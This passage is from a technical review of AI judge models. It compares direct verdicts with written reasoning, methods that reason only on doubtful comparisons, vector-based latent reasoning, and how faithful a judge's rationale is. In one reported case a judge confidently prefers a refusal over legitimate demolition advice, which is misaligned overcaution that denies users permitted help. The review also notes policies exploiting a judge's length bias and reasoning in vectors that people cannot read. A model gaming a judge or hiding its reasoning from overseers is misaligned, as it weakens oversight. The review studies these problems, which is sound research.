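Writing the 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds on one GPU, and scoring them with a scalar verifier took 1.66 seconds. Checking each solution twice with Heimdall, a generative verifier, took 3,424 seconds. Even one written check per solution used about 76 times as much arithmetic as the scalar verifier. Most of this difference comes from model size, because Heimdall has 32 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the scalar verifier. If arithmetic is proportional to model size, the written reasoning accounts for a factor of only about 3.5.

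Combining scores with self-consistency beat Heimdall with two checks per solution by up to 15.3 points when the budget was under about 22 minutes per problem. With larger budgets, generating more solutions added little, and Heimdall did better. A quick verdict was therefore a poor way to choose an answer by itself, but it improved a vote with little extra compute.

### Switching reasoning on and off

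None of these experiments isolates the effect of reasoning on a judge that compares two answers. The Qwen3 models allow such a test because a developer can switch their extended reasoning on or off without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues ran it on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
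| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 times as many |

The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Even with reasoning off, the judge was prompted to write a short explanation before its verdict, so the experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning. A true direct verdict would have saved more tokens, but it might also have been less accurate, especially for the smallest judge, given how badly Wang and colleagues' small judges did when they had to name a winner immediately.

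In one of the mathematics examples, the problem was to find how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contributes an extra factor. Answer B undercounted the contribution of 49. The judge chose B for its more detailed explanation when reasoning was off, but did the calculation and chose A when reasoning was on.

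In a medical example, reasoning led the judge to reject the labelled answer. The question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration, but the judge concentrated on the pitch of the tuning fork. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reasoning bringing in irrelevant considerations. However, the judge that got it right also had a weak reason, since it preferred the labelled answer partly for its detail. A judge without the medical knowledge may be guessing on a question like this, whether it reasons or not.

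Jayarao and colleagues measured accuracy as well as computation. They showed their judges every RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 / 83.0 | 86.5 / 93.0 | 95.1 / 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 44.5 / 46.6 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 / 48.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 84.2 / 87.7 |
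| Reasoning | 51.5 / 70.3 | 65.8 / 86.9 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

Written reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score by 10.5 points on average, with less than twice the computation. Nearly all of the gain came from harder chat and from the reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95% of the time without written reasoning, so there were few errors to correct.

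When Jayarao and colleagues added a written rubric to the prompt instead of switching reasoning on, the largest judge's accuracy on safety questions rose to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with reasoning. The rubric, which defined a correct refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests, among other things, also took less computation than reasoning. A judge can't work out a developer's safety policy by thinking harder about the two answers, so it makes sense that stating the policy helped more. With the rubric, however, the smallest judge's accuracy fell to 44.0%.

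Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to the length and order of the answers. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. When the answers were swapped, reasoning raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%. Advocates of direct verdicts need to address the padding result, because a policy in training can learn to exploit a judge's preference for long answers.

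### Judging with a reference answer

Many judges are given a correct solution to compare with, which makes the task much easier. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a question, the reference answer and a model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Each judge answered once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The 10-token limit leaves room for little more than the verdict, so this test is closer to a direct verdict than the Qwen3 experiments. Thirteen judges completed both versions, with 64,824 judgments in each.

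On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges did better with the quick verdict, mostly by 2 to 7 points on individual test sets. On tests of general reasoning, which had the largest gaps, eight of the 13 did better with written reasoning. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with a quick verdict and 94.6% with reasoning.

The table gives overall accuracy for some of the judges.

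| Judge | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 89.6 | 87.2 |

All four judges with at least 8 billion parameters did better overall with the quick verdict, while seven of the nine smaller ones did better with reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues argue that more thought adds little on mathematics because a judge can match one number with another. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judges also had the correct answer on WinoGrande. One difference is that the judges had a full worked solution for the mathematics questions but only the final answer for WinoGrande.

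Laddha and colleagues' scoring method may also have favoured quick verdicts. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, and in the quick prompt they told the judge to look only at that answer. A judge that reasoned through every step might find a real mistake in a solution that happened to end with the right number, and if it rejected the solution, they counted its verdict as wrong.

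Proofs are harder to judge this way because they often have no final number to match. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade proofs of Olympiad problems, given a reference proof, and compared their pass or fail decisions with those of human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at its default setting, using about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof. At a higher setting, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and changed ten decisions, but the changes cancelled out and agreement stayed at 84.0%. The cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

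GPT-OSS-120B responded very differently. On another sample of 200 proofs, its agreement with the experts rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest setting. The 72% was only a little better than the roughly 69% a judge would have scored by failing every proof, since the experts had failed most of them.

Grayzel's results show that extra reasoning can stop improving a judge's accuracy, but not how a direct verdict would compare, because neither judge gave one. They also suggest that a larger judge isn't always a better use of money. At its highest setting, GPT-OSS graded the first 200 proofs for $0.32 and agreed with the experts on 87.5% of them, though its average over four runs was 85.1%. That is at least as good as Gemini at its default setting, for less than a twentieth of the price.

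### Easy and close comparisons

Whether most comparisons are easy depends on where the answers come from. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two sets of comparisons from the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each answered every question. In the hard set, all six answers came from one capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders.

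These tests, called SAGE, need no labels because they measure consistency. One measure is the share of pairs for which a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict on 7.2% of pairs in the easy set and 25.0% in the hard set. The other measure is the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. Across 13 judges, inconsistency was roughly three times as high on the hard set as on the easy one.

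This weakens the argument that most comparisons are easy, at least for training. A judge that compares chatbots from different companies will get many pairs like those in the easy set. But in group relative policy optimisation, all the answers in a group come from one policy, as in the hard set, so many of the comparisons will be close. They may get closer during training if the policy's answers become more alike.

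Written reasoning may not settle close comparisons, because some hard pairs may have no clear winner. When Feng and colleagues showed the two orders of a pair to different people, the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

Feng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It became more consistent as the effort increased, but they describe the gain as minor. A fixed rubric helped more. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and used them for every pair, changed verdicts fell by 16.1% and the ranking measure by 11.0%. They conclude that judges often change their criteria from one pair to the next. Writing a rubric is also a form of reasoning that takes little computation per comparison, because six answers make 30 comparisons when each pair appears in both orders, and the same rubric is used for all 30.

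These gains in consistency may not improve accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. Across the 13 judges, however, the less consistent ones also made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

### Where a direct verdict is enough

The studies' results differ most sharply on mathematics. Reasoning gave the Qwen3 judges some of their largest gains there, but most of Laddha and colleagues' judges did better without it. The difference is most likely due to whether the judges had a reference answer. With one, a judge can often compare two numbers instead of solving the problem, or at least following the solution closely enough to find the mistake. A direct verdict is therefore a reasonable default for checking final results against a known answer, but it is risky for finding an error in a calculation when no reference answer is available.

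Written reasoning is less useful for knowledge questions because it is hard to recover by reasoning a fact that the judge hasn't learned. A judge that has learned that Mars is red because of iron oxide can give its verdict in one token. Without that fact, a long trace may only lead it to the wrong answer. For safety judgments, it seems better to add a clear rubric before adding a trace, provided the judge is capable enough to follow the rubric.

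Stronger judges can also manage more without written reasoning. In one experiment, GPT-4o could name the better answer without an explanation, while the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could not do so reliably. But a judge can be too weak for reasoning to make it reliable. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-0.6B got fewer than half of the harder chat and safety comparisons right. A developer with a judge this weak would do better to replace it before paying for reasoning traces.

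Most of these paired tests used models not trained specifically to judge. This probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, because such models have been trained extensively to reason before answering but little to give an immediate preference. Training on verdicts can close the gap, but the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained this way still fell well behind on unfamiliar reasoning questions. A developer who relies on direct verdicts should therefore test the judge again whenever the prompts change.

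Reasoning appears to add much less overhead in Jayarao and colleagues' study of Qwen3-4B than in Zhang and colleagues' study, partly because Jayarao's team counted arithmetic operations while Zhang's counted tokens. The measured benefit of reasoning was also larger in Jayarao's study, at 10.5 points compared with 4.5 in Zhang's. The two teams used different benchmarks, and the short explanations in Zhang's prompt may already have provided some of the benefit of reasoning.

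For comparing two models over many prompts, a less accurate judge can be the better buy. Suppose the first model gives the better answer on a share *q* of prompts, and the judge is right with probability *p* whichever model wins. The judge will then prefer the first model on a share

1/2 + (2p − 1) × (q − 1/2)

of prompts. Its errors pull the result towards one half, and the number of prompts needed to detect a small difference grows in proportion to 1 / (2p − 1)². A judge with 82.0% accuracy needs about 1.3 times as many prompts as one with 86.5%. If a trace makes each judgment 4.3 times as expensive, as in the example of a typical small judge, the less accurate judge is much cheaper overall, as long as extra prompts and answers cost little.

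This works only if the judge's errors fall equally on both models. If one model writes longer answers and the judge favours length, more prompts will only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

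## The case for reasoning only on doubtful comparisons

A reasoning trace is worth generating only when it corrects a wrong verdict. If the judge would have picked the same answer without it, the trace uses more tokens but doesn't improve accuracy. Reasoning also sometimes changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. A developer can avoid much of this waste by getting a direct verdict first and having the judge reason only when that verdict looks doubtful. Doubtful verdicts are hard to identify, however, because nobody has the correct labels during a training run.

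### What selective reasoning costs

Suppose the judge reasons about a share *q* of comparisons, and each trace with its final verdict takes *T* tokens. Every comparison also needs one token for the first verdict, so the average number of generated tokens is

1 + qT.

If the judge writes a 1,000-token trace for 30% of comparisons (*q* = 0.3), it generates an average of 301 tokens per comparison, instead of the 1,001 it would generate if it always reasoned. The cost falls by a smaller proportion because the judge still reads every prompt. For the typical small judge, a million judgments would cost about $120, compared with $260 if it always reasoned and $60 if it never did.

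The effect on accuracy depends on which comparisons the judge reasons about. If it reasons about a share *q* of all comparisons, and reasoning corrects a share *f* of those verdicts and makes a share *b* wrong, overall accuracy changes by *q*(*f* − *b*). Reasoning about a random 30% of comparisons would give about 30% of the benefit of reasoning about all of them, so a signal of doubt is useful only if the 30% it selects give more than that.

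### How CAMEL works

CAMEL, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses the verdict margin to decide when to reason. The judge, built on Qwen3-14B, first gives a direct verdict. If the log-probabilities of A and B differ by at least 5, the default threshold, that verdict stands. If the margin is smaller, the judge writes a reflection comparing the two answers and gives a second verdict, which replaces the first. The system measures the margin before the reflection because a judge can look certain of almost any verdict after writing out its reasoning.

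A margin of 5 means that one verdict is about 148 times as probable as the other, so the more probable verdict has a probability of 99.3%. The judge therefore reasons whenever that probability is below 99.3%.

One comparison in RM-Bench is about F-centres, the defects that give some crystals their colour. Answer A correctly describes them as electrons trapped where a negative ion is missing, while answer B describes the missing ion as positive. The judge first chose B with a margin of 1.62, or a probability of about 83%. Since this was below the threshold, it wrote a reflection, identified B's wrong ion as a basic error, and switched to A.

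Even before Zhu and colleagues trained the judge, verdicts with larger margins were more often correct. This held for Qwen3-14B and six other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on general preferences, code and mathematics.

A judge trained to reflect can get a high reward by repeating its first verdicts if most of them are right, whatever it writes in between. Zhu and colleagues therefore used each training comparison twice, once with A inserted as the first verdict and once with B. One of the two is always wrong, so a judge that always repeats the first verdict is right exactly half the time. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct second verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and the reward applied only to the reflection and the second verdict.

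Margins became smaller after this training, so the same threshold sends more comparisons to reflection than it would have before. A developer should therefore choose the threshold using the finished judge.

### How much of the benefit CAMEL keeps

Zhu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways: with the first verdict only, with reflection below the threshold, and with reflection every time.

| Variant | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
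|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflection below the threshold | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Reflection every time | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

The CAMEL variant that always reflects produced the 82.9% average that Zhu and colleagues give as their main result. The selective variant averages 81.1%, still above the 79.7% of the best earlier model in their comparison, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters.

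Selective reflection kept about 70% of the average gain, but its value varied by benchmark. On RewardBench, the judge reflected on about a third of comparisons and kept more than four-fifths of the gain. On RM-Bench, it reflected on 41% and kept about three-quarters. On JudgeBench, it reflected on 66% and kept only 61%, so choosing comparisons at random would have done about as well.

A developer can adjust the threshold to suit a budget. The next table shows the results at three settings. Its accuracies at a threshold of 5 differ from the main results by up to three points, so the table's figures are best compared with each other.

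| Benchmark | Threshold | Share with reflection | Accuracy | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3 | 10.2% | 93.5 | 105 |
| RewardBench | 5 | 32.7% | 94.2 | 298 |
| RewardBench | 7 | 74.2% | 94.3 | 560 |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 16.7% | 81.3 | 219 |
| RM-Bench | 5 | 41.3% | 84.9 | 505 |
| RM-Bench | 7 | 76.1% | 87.2 | 784 |
| JudgeBench | 3 | 34.4% | 65.6 | 610 |
| JudgeBench | 5 | 66.1% | 67.1 | 1,114 |
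| JudgeBench | 7 | 89.8% | 66.0 | 1,459 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 nearly doubled the tokens used on RewardBench and improved the score there by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points on RM-Bench. Doubtful comparisons also produced longer traces. The average trace on RewardBench was about 1,000 tokens at a threshold of 3 and 750 at a threshold of 7, which includes easier comparisons, so skipping two-thirds of the traces saves less than two-thirds of the tokens.

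In a training run, where many comparisons are close, the share that needs reflection may be nearer to JudgeBench's 66% than to RewardBench's 33%.

### Whether the inserted verdicts matter

The figures from Zhu and colleagues suggest that training with both inserted verdicts adds little accuracy, although the team calls it crucial. They also trained a judge without inserted verdicts, sampling twice as many outputs per comparison to keep the amount of training equal. When both judges always reflected, the one trained without inserted verdicts averaged 82.7% and CAMEL averaged 82.9%. CAMEL scored 2.8 points higher on RewardBench and 0.2 points higher on RM-Bench, but 2.6 points lower on JudgeBench.

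The judge trained without inserted verdicts was also better at direct verdicts, averaging 79.2% compared with CAMEL's 76.8%. On RM-Bench, its direct verdicts scored 83.5%, higher than selective CAMEL's score using several hundred tokens on average. Its direct verdicts were probably better because its training rewarded them, whereas CAMEL's reward never applied to the first verdict.

Reflection still raised this judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 62.9% to 74.2%. Adding a threshold to this judge might work better than CAMEL does, because its first verdicts are stronger.

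The ablation also shows that the benefit of reflection depends on how the model was trained. Reflection raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points after supervised fine-tuning on verdicts alone, but by 3.5 points after reinforcement learning without inserted verdicts.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

A threshold cannot catch errors that the judge makes with high confidence. If CAMEL's probabilities were accurate, fewer than 0.7% of the verdicts above the threshold would be wrong, but the actual error rates were much higher.

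| Benchmark | Share above threshold | Errors above threshold | Errors below threshold | Confident errors that reflection would correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 8 of 48 |

The margin separates safer verdicts from riskier ones on every benchmark. But on RM-Bench, about a third of the wrong first verdicts had margins above the threshold. Reflection would have corrected many of these, although it would presumably have made some correct verdicts wrong too.

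In a chemistry comparison from JudgeBench, both answers set up the same equation, but one took a fourth root incorrectly in the last step. The judge chose the incorrect answer with a margin of 7.5, or a probability above 99.9%. When Zhu and colleagues made it reflect anyway, it recalculated the root and changed its verdict.

Reflection did not correct the judge's error in a comparison where a user had asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property. The judge confidently preferred a refusal to an answer that covered permits, asbestos checks and professional demolition. When Zhu and colleagues made it reflect, it still chose the refusal, on the grounds that it was safer not to promote destruction. Having the judge reflect on more comparisons would not correct this kind of error, because its standard for a good answer is wrong.

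### Adding a second measure of confidence

The margin compares only A and B, so it can mislead when the judge gives most of the probability to other tokens, as some Qwen3 judges did on JudgeBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second measure to detect such cases. Its judge, F/S-RM, has a fast mode that gives a direct verdict and a slow mode that reasons first.

The first measure is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The second takes the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B and averages their negative log-probabilities. A low average means that tokens other than the two verdicts have noticeable probability.

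Each threshold is the measure's average over training comparisons that the fast mode judged correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the threshold for the first measure was 0.642. If no probability goes to other tokens, that corresponds to 82% for one verdict and 18% for the other, a much lower threshold than CAMEL's 99.3%.

The system switches to reasoning by adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt, a cue the model was trained to follow with a reasoning trace. Because only this word is new, prefix caching cut the wait for the first token of the trace from 94 to 36 milliseconds, a small reduction given that a full judgment with reasoning takes about 27 seconds.

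| Benchmark | Fast only | Selective | Slow only | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 6.2% |

F/S-RM lost almost no accuracy, but it skipped reasoning less often than CAMEL. It kept the fast verdict in 38.9% of 14,632 judgments, and in only 8.4% of the judgments on JudgeBench. Of the 5,687 fast verdicts it kept, 214 were wrong, and the slow mode would have corrected 64 of those errors.

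In Wu and colleagues' formula, the judge reasons only if both measures are low. That rule would save more tokens than using either measure alone, but in their results the combined rule saved fewer. The results therefore look more like those of a rule in which the judge reasons if either measure is low.

The difference between P(A) and P(B) may be the better signal by itself. Used alone, it reduced token use by 57.7% on RewardBench, 36.5% on RM-Bench and 28.8% on JudgeBench. Compared with reasoning every time, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, and rose by 1.0 on JudgeBench. Adding the second measure mainly made the system more cautious.

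Both sizes of judge skipped reasoning most often on safety questions, where reasoning tends to help least. On RM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter version kept its fast verdict for 83% of safety comparisons, 7% of mathematics comparisons and 1% of code comparisons.

Selective reasoning also reduced the average time per judgment by 27% when one GPU handled one comparison at a time. A training step that needs every judgment would still have to wait for the longest trace. In that case, the saving comes from running fewer traces at once.

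On JudgeBench, reasoning in the slow mode corrected a wrong fast verdict in 25.7% of comparisons but overturned a correct one in 18.1%. A system that always chose the mode that was right would score 90.3%. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that better selection could raise accuracy a lot, but part of the gap is luck, since at least one of two independent coin tosses would match the label 75% of the time.

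### Checking whether quick answers agree

Without token probabilities, a developer can sample several quick answers and see whether they match. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, do this with a system called E-GRM, which samples five answers and returns the shared answer if at least four agree. Otherwise, the model writes several reasoned responses and a small scoring model picks the best.

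Xue and colleagues measured the savings on competition mathematics problems that the model had to solve, not on comparisons between two answers. The quick answers agreed on 58% of the problems. Selective reasoning took 15.7 trillion operations and 2.2 seconds, compared with 23.4 trillion operations and 3.4 seconds for reasoning every time, a saving of about a third in each. (The text gives savings of 49% and 62%, but 49% is how much computation increases when the model always reasons.) Selective reasoning was also more accurate, at 78.4% compared with 75.2%.

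It is not entirely clear which trigger produced these results, because an appendix describes a different one, in which the model writes a single response and the system checks it for step-by-step reasoning.

Agreement is a weaker signal when only two verdicts are possible. Five random guesses at the answer to a mathematics problem will almost never match, but if a judge tosses a coin five times to choose between A and B, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of its verdicts will agree.

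Agreement between samples also fails to catch errors that the judge makes consistently. A judge that picks the wrong answer in 90% of its samples will pass the agreement test with that answer about 92% of the time. If token probabilities are available, there is little reason to sample direct verdicts, since one pass gives the probability that the samples would estimate.

### Asking a stronger judge

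A model that reasons about a comparison it has already judged may repeat its first mistake, so a developer can send doubtful comparisons to a stronger model instead. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that consults DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, when an 8-billion-parameter scalar model is uncertain, within a fixed budget. The saving depends on how often the system consults DeepSeek-R1, and each consultation takes more computation than it would with a small judge because the large model has to read the whole prompt from the beginning.

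In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this system scored 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench at its best setting. On RM-Bench, it scored 93.6% when the correct answer had the more attractive style, but only 65.3% when the wrong answer did. F/S-RM's scores were 89.0% and 87.0%.

A likely explanation is that the scalar model often misjudges attractive answers with high confidence, so it never sends those comparisons to the second judge, and a stronger second judge can correct only the comparisons it receives. DeepSeek-R1 may also have made some of the errors itself.

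### Training a router

All these signals come from the first model's own uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues, who tested Qwen3 judges with reasoning on and off, instead trained a separate router to predict when reasoning would be worthwhile. Their method, RACER, turns the question and both answers into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents their content. A small neural network then uses the embedding to select whether the judge should reason, before the judge gives any verdict.

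To train the router, Zhang and colleagues ran the judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled comparisons and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it used. The simplest version of the router would maximise accuracy on this data while keeping average token use within a budget *C*. But a router trained on easy chat questions might exceed the budget, or skip reasoning too often, on harder ones.

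RACER therefore allows for data that differs from its training set. It maximises the lowest accuracy, and limits the highest inference cost, across all reweightings of the training data within a set distance of the original.

1. The router chooses a mode for each comparison in a batch. The system looks up whether the verdict was correct, *r* (1 or 0), and its cost, *c*.
2. For accuracy, each comparison gets a weight proportional to exp(−r/s). If *s* is 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. A smaller *s* gives errors even more weight.
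3. For cost, each comparison gets a weight proportional to exp(c/s), so expensive ones count more.
4. The router is updated to raise weighted accuracy minus λ times weighted cost, where λ acts as a price on tokens. A small bonus for varied choices keeps the router from settling on one mode too early.
5. Training then adjusts λ to keep spending under control.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of weighting separately. When the new data was cheaper to judge than the training data, weighting the errors gave the best accuracy. When the new data was more expensive, weighting the costs kept spending within the budget, but at lower accuracy. A developer therefore has to decide whether overspending or extra errors would do more harm.

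On data similar to its training data, RACER matched and often beat the accuracy of reasoning on every comparison, with about half the tokens. On JudgeBench and the two RewardBench tests, Zhang and colleagues compared it with three earlier routers, allowing each an average of four times as many tokens as a judge uses with reasoning off. RACER beat the best of them by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the size of the judge. It used the same number of tokens as its closest rival with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and slightly more with the other two judges.

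The router does not use the judge's confidence, so it could learn to send a type of problem to reasoning even if the judge is usually confident about it. However, it is likely to miss small details. For example, changing "negative ion" to "positive ion" makes an answer about F-centres wrong but may barely change the embedding. The router also requires labelled comparisons and new training data for each judge, while routing by margin requires only a threshold.

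### Shortening every trace

A developer can also save tokens by having the judge reason about every comparison in a shorter form, so that confident errors no longer skip the reasoning stage. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such judge, LatentGRM, which reasons in vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of words.

An ordinary language model chooses one token at each step and uses that token's embedding as the next input. LatentGRM uses a weighted mixture of several embeddings:

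z = Σ α_v E(v),

where E(v) is the embedding of token *v* and α_v is its weight. A mixture might combine "met", "accurate" and "clear", for example, so one step can carry information that would take several words to write.

Training begins with 35,612 written judgments, each of which checks two answers against a list of criteria. An encoder compresses these judgments into about one vector per eight tokens. A decoder receives the vectors for the first part of a judgment and learns to write the rest and give the verdict, so the vectors have to preserve the information the decoder needs. The decoder then becomes the judge and learns to generate the vectors itself, without a written judgment to compress.

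The encoder tries to split the text at the ends of sentences and clauses. With five votes, this raised average accuracy on four test sets by 1.8 points compared with splitting after every eighth token.

Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that wrote its reasoning in words, using the same training data, base models and criteria. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter versions with five votes.

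| | Written reasoning | LatentGRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on eight test sets | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| Steps per judgment on four of the sets | 582 to 721 | 64 to 79 |
| Relative speed on those four sets | 1 | 6.1 to 7.0 |

LatentGRM's lead comes almost entirely from a 6.4-point advantage on the Focus part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether answers stay on topic. The averages on the other seven sets were practically equal. Compression therefore preserved accuracy, but there is little sign that it improves judging in general.

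LatentGRM reduced the number of steps much more than F/S-RM did. A judge that skipped comparisons would have to reason about only 11% of them to cut its average trace to a ninth of the length. Shorter traces also mean that voting takes fewer steps. Five LatentGRM judgments took about 370 steps on ordinary chat, compared with 660 for one written judgment. Across the eight test sets, voting with five LatentGRM judgments averaged 69.0%, compared with 65.0% for a single written judgment.

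These timings exclude writing the criteria, which another 8-billion-parameter model did in advance. In a training run, the developer would need new criteria for each prompt but could reuse them for every comparison of answers to that prompt.

Nobody can read the vectors directly, so Yuan and colleagues trained a separate interpreter to turn them back into text. They tested it on 607 judgments. When a judgment included a result for every criterion, the interpreter recovered all the results 94% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that saw only the prompt. It was less accurate at recovering the reasons. Its explanations scored 74.7% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 56.4% for the prompt-only model.

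However, the vectors in this test came from the encoder, which took the written judgments as input, so the test shows that the interpreter can decompress text. When LatentGRM judges by itself, there is no original text to check the interpretation against, and a fluent explanation could be wrong without anyone noticing.

Yuan and colleagues have evidence that the judge's own vectors affect its verdicts. For 398 comparisons, they changed one criterion to favour a particular answer and had the judge generate vectors under the new criteria. They then inserted those vectors into a prompt that still had the original criteria. This moved the judge's log-odds towards the favoured answer by an average of 2.75, enough to turn an even choice into a probability of 94%. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had much less effect. The vectors therefore carry information about the criteria,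 and the judge uses it, but a reader still depends on the interpreter to learn what it is.

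## What a written judgment reveals about the verdict

A judge that reasons in vectors lacks one of the main advantages of a generative judge, reasons that people can read. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, that scores alone lack interpretability, and that written rationales make judgments more reliable and help people take part in the evaluation.

Several traces already discussed contain mistakes that a reader could catch and that need different remedies. RM-R1 got a fact about sickle-cell disease wrong, which a doctor could correct. The untrained judge in the ocean animals comparison overlooked an instruction. CAMEL's judge preferred a refusal to sensible demolition advice, and a developer could change that preference with a clearer rubric. Someone who disagrees with a scalar score has no such mistake to point to.

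A critique can also help improve the answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise a small model's answers using only a judge's critiques. On HumanEval+, a coding test, 77.1% of the original programs were correct. Revision raised this to 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained only on verdicts, and to 87.2% with critiques from a judge that had also learned from people's written comments. Gemini is much stronger than the model that wrote the programs, so it probably accounts for some of the improvement. But it did the editing in both cases, so the 4.9-point difference between the two judges comes from their critiques.

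### Readable, sound and faithful

The case for transparency combines three claims: people can read the judge's written reasoning, the reasons in it are good, and those reasons produced the verdict. The first is nearly always true of a judge that writes in plain language, but either of the other two can be false on its own.

In the leap-day comparison, a judge might choose "Three" because it prefers short answers, and then count the days correctly in its trace. Its reasons would be sound but not faithful. Another judge might skip 29 February and choose "Two days" because of that error. Its trace would faithfully show the bad reasoning, and a reader could find the mistake in it.

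Language models can write a plausible case for either side. To create training examples, Ye and colleagues told a model which answer was better and had it write a judgment to match, once with the correct answer and once with the wrong one. They used the first judgment as a good example and the second as a bad one. A fluent argument for an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is better, or that the judge chose it because of that argument.

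### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Researchers can check whether a judge's reasons are good by comparing them with the reasons people gave for the same preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which human experts explained their choices. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technical subjects, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons and left out vague ones. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven reasons.

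Each judge then had to list its main reasons, typically five, before giving a verdict. Another model matched them to the human reasons and gave each match a score from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single broad remark could not count several times. The resulting measure, called rationale consistency, is the average over all comparisons of

total match score / number of human reasons.

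In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and matched three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but matched none of them. It praised B's emoji, clear labels and statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking their length. Both judges get full marks for accuracy, but o3 scores 75% for rationale consistency and o3-mini scores 0%.

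Among 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The score is the share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gave, so a valid reason that the experts did not mention does not raise the score. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. If the experts gave seven reasons, a judge limited to five cannot score above 5/7. The ranking of models seems more reliable than the scores. Two different models used to match the reasons gave almost the same results, and the ranking was similar on 207 creative writing comparisons with reasons from other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

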